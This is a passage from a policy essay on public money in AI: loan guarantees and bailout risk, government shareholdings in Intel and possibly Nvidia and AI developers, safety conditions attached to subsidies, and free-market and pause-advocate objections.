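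| | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Taxpayers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $4 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Federal guarantee | $2 billion | $0 | $3 billion |

If a project with a federally guaranteed loan succeeds, the owners keep the profit and taxpayers get at most a fee. Owners who risk less of their own money also have less reason to be careful. Federal law requires agencies to budget for the expected cost of their guarantees, but an estimate made in good years can be far too low, since a slump in AI would hit many borrowers at once.

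OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started a public argument about government guarantees in November 2025 when she said that a backstop could reduce the cost of financing and let companies borrow more against each project. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly", but she later said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day her chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He distinguished these from guarantees for US chip factories, which the company had discussed with the government.

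Senator Elizabeth Warren did not accept the denial. In January 2026 she asked Altman under what circumstances OpenAI would seek a rescue. She thought the company seemed to be "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to share its losses with the public, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

The question became more urgent in the fall of 2026. On October 22, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a risk to the whole economy. Two weeks later the Nasdaq stock index fell 5.5 percent in a day, and chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According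 to Reuters, the bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

Falling share prices mainly hurt shareholders, who chose to take the risk. A large debt default is more likely to prompt government intervention, because it can weaken lenders and insurers whose customers never invested in AI. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Private lenders hold many AI-related assets, and their parent firms often own life insurers that buy risky loans. If such an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders, usually up to a limit. The fund charges the surviving insurers, and many states let them deduct those charges from their taxes. State taxpayers could therefore cover part of the loss without any legislature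 voting for a bailout.

Opposition to an AI bailout crosses party lines. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject one in advance under any circumstances, and conservative columnist Daniel Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026) compares the danger with the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009. But investors may not believe a promise to refuse a bailout, because a government facing a financial crisis has strong reasons to break it. It would be more credible to set limits, before a crisis, on how much AI debt banks and insurers can hold.

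*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, *The Nation*, 2026) argues that a disguised bailout has already begun. It cites a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to exempt some data center debt from its rules on packaging loans for sale. Calling faster permits a bailout is a stretch, because they also help healthy companies and cost taxpayers little. The exemption is more worrying because it makes risky debt easier to spread through the financial system.

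### The government as shareholder

The federal government had stakes in 41 companies by December 1, 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known is Intel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares of the chipmaker at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026).

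A good argument for the purchase is that the government had already awarded Intel the money as grants, and the shares gave taxpayers something in return. But the deal removed terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant that let the government take back money or share in profits. The stake came with no board seat, and the department agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the government has little formal say over how the company uses the money.

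The government's informal power may be considerable. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board materials that became public through a shareholder lawsuit. They record advice to Intel's finance chief that "rejection will have consequences", and that the board should consider how the administration could help Intel, "including with customers". If a government finds customers for one chipmaker, it is working against competitors that it also regulates.

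It is also unclear whether the purchase was legal. According to The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes in 7 More Companies*, Intel shareholders argue in a Delaware case that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law behind the grants, lets the Commerce Department give grants, loans and guarantees but not buy shares. Roytburg found that only one of the agencies holding stakes, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority from Congress to own shares, and that no public list covers all the stakes. After the 2008 crisis, by contrast, Congress gave its bank rescue program a special inspector general and an oversight panel.

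The federal government may buy a stake in Nvidia next. President Trump has talked about it, and White House officials told Semafor to take him seriously. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reports that Bessent has warned against the idea. Nvidia does not need the money. The Commerce Department also decides which Nvidia chips may go to China, and the government already takes a share of the revenue from some of those sales. If that share were 15 percent, approving $10 billion of exports would bring in $1.5 billion. That revenue would be a poor reason to approve the exports if the chips would strengthen China's military.

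The government could also take shares in AI developers. In June Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the AI revolution, a position close to Senator Bernie Sanders's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Altman has reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The plan would spread the gains from AI more widely if the companies prosper, but Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that it would conflict with the government's role as their regulator.

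Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, so the government's 5 percent stake is worth $50 billion. If an order to delay a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper, or 500 times CAISI's annual budget. The public would still gain if the order prevented more than $5 billion in harm. But a falling share price is immediately visible to officials, unlike a catastrophe that was prevented. Presidents also like to take credit for gains, as Trump has with Intel's.

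Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to an independent fund that cannot vote them or talk to regulators, and by moving AI oversight out of the Commerce Department. A tax on profits would raise money with less conflict, because the government would benefit when companies did well, as it does in every industry, but would have no special interest in the share price of a few firms.

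### Conditions on the money

If governments subsidize AI companies, they can ask for something in return, such as public access to data centers. A data center with 100,000 chips that reserved a tenth of its time for researchers would provide about 88 million chip-hours a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that time would be worth $219 million, seven times NAIRR's annual budget.

A federal loan could impose safety duties that go beyond existing law, such as requiring the borrower to let CAISI test its models before release or to follow an auditor's recommendations. The company would accept these terms by contract, so the government would not need a new regulatory statute, though it would still need authority from Congress to make the loan. The Constitution also limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that health groups adopt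 a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the funded program.

Giving taxpayers a share of the returns makes sense when a company's success depends on public risk-taking. Tesla got a $465 million federal loan in 2010 and repaid it early, which ended the government's right to buy shares that later became very valuable. The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt with a $535 million federally guaranteed loan. Taxpayers bore most of that loss but received little beyond interest from Tesla, and a larger share of Tesla's gains could have helped cover it.

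Conditions on public funding bind only the companies that accept it. The richest developers could turn down a loan with strict safety terms, so the terms would bind weaker companies but not those with the most capable models. States have even less bargaining power, because a company can move its data center to a neighboring state without such terms. Safety duties that matter for the public should therefore be in laws that apply whether or not a company takes a subsidy.

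### The case for funding nothing

Some free-market advocates would reject all three uses of public money. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI without a federal guarantee, so it is hard to argue that good projects lack funding. Politicians also have trouble predicting which companies will succeed, and they tend to protect the ones they have backed. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) adds that public stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. These arguments are convincing against data center subsidies and most stakes in profitable companies, but less so against independent testing, which mostly protects people who have no relationship with the developer and no practical way to pay for the testing together.

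Supporters of a pause think companies are already building dangerous systems too quickly, so a public frontier model or a subsidized data center would make matters worse even if it made money. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. On this view, a CERN for AI would be one more competitor, and a government that owns shares in developers would have a financial reason not to stop them. Sanders wants both a pause and public ownership, so he would have to deal with this conflict.

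Some pause supporters also distrust safety research, because it can make a dangerous model look safe enough to release. But scientists would almost certainly need to do a great deal of this research to reach the agreement that the statement demands. A pause would also need inspectors who could detect secret training runs, and companies have little reason to pay for those inspectors. So even a government that wanted to stop frontier development would have to spend money on testing and verification.
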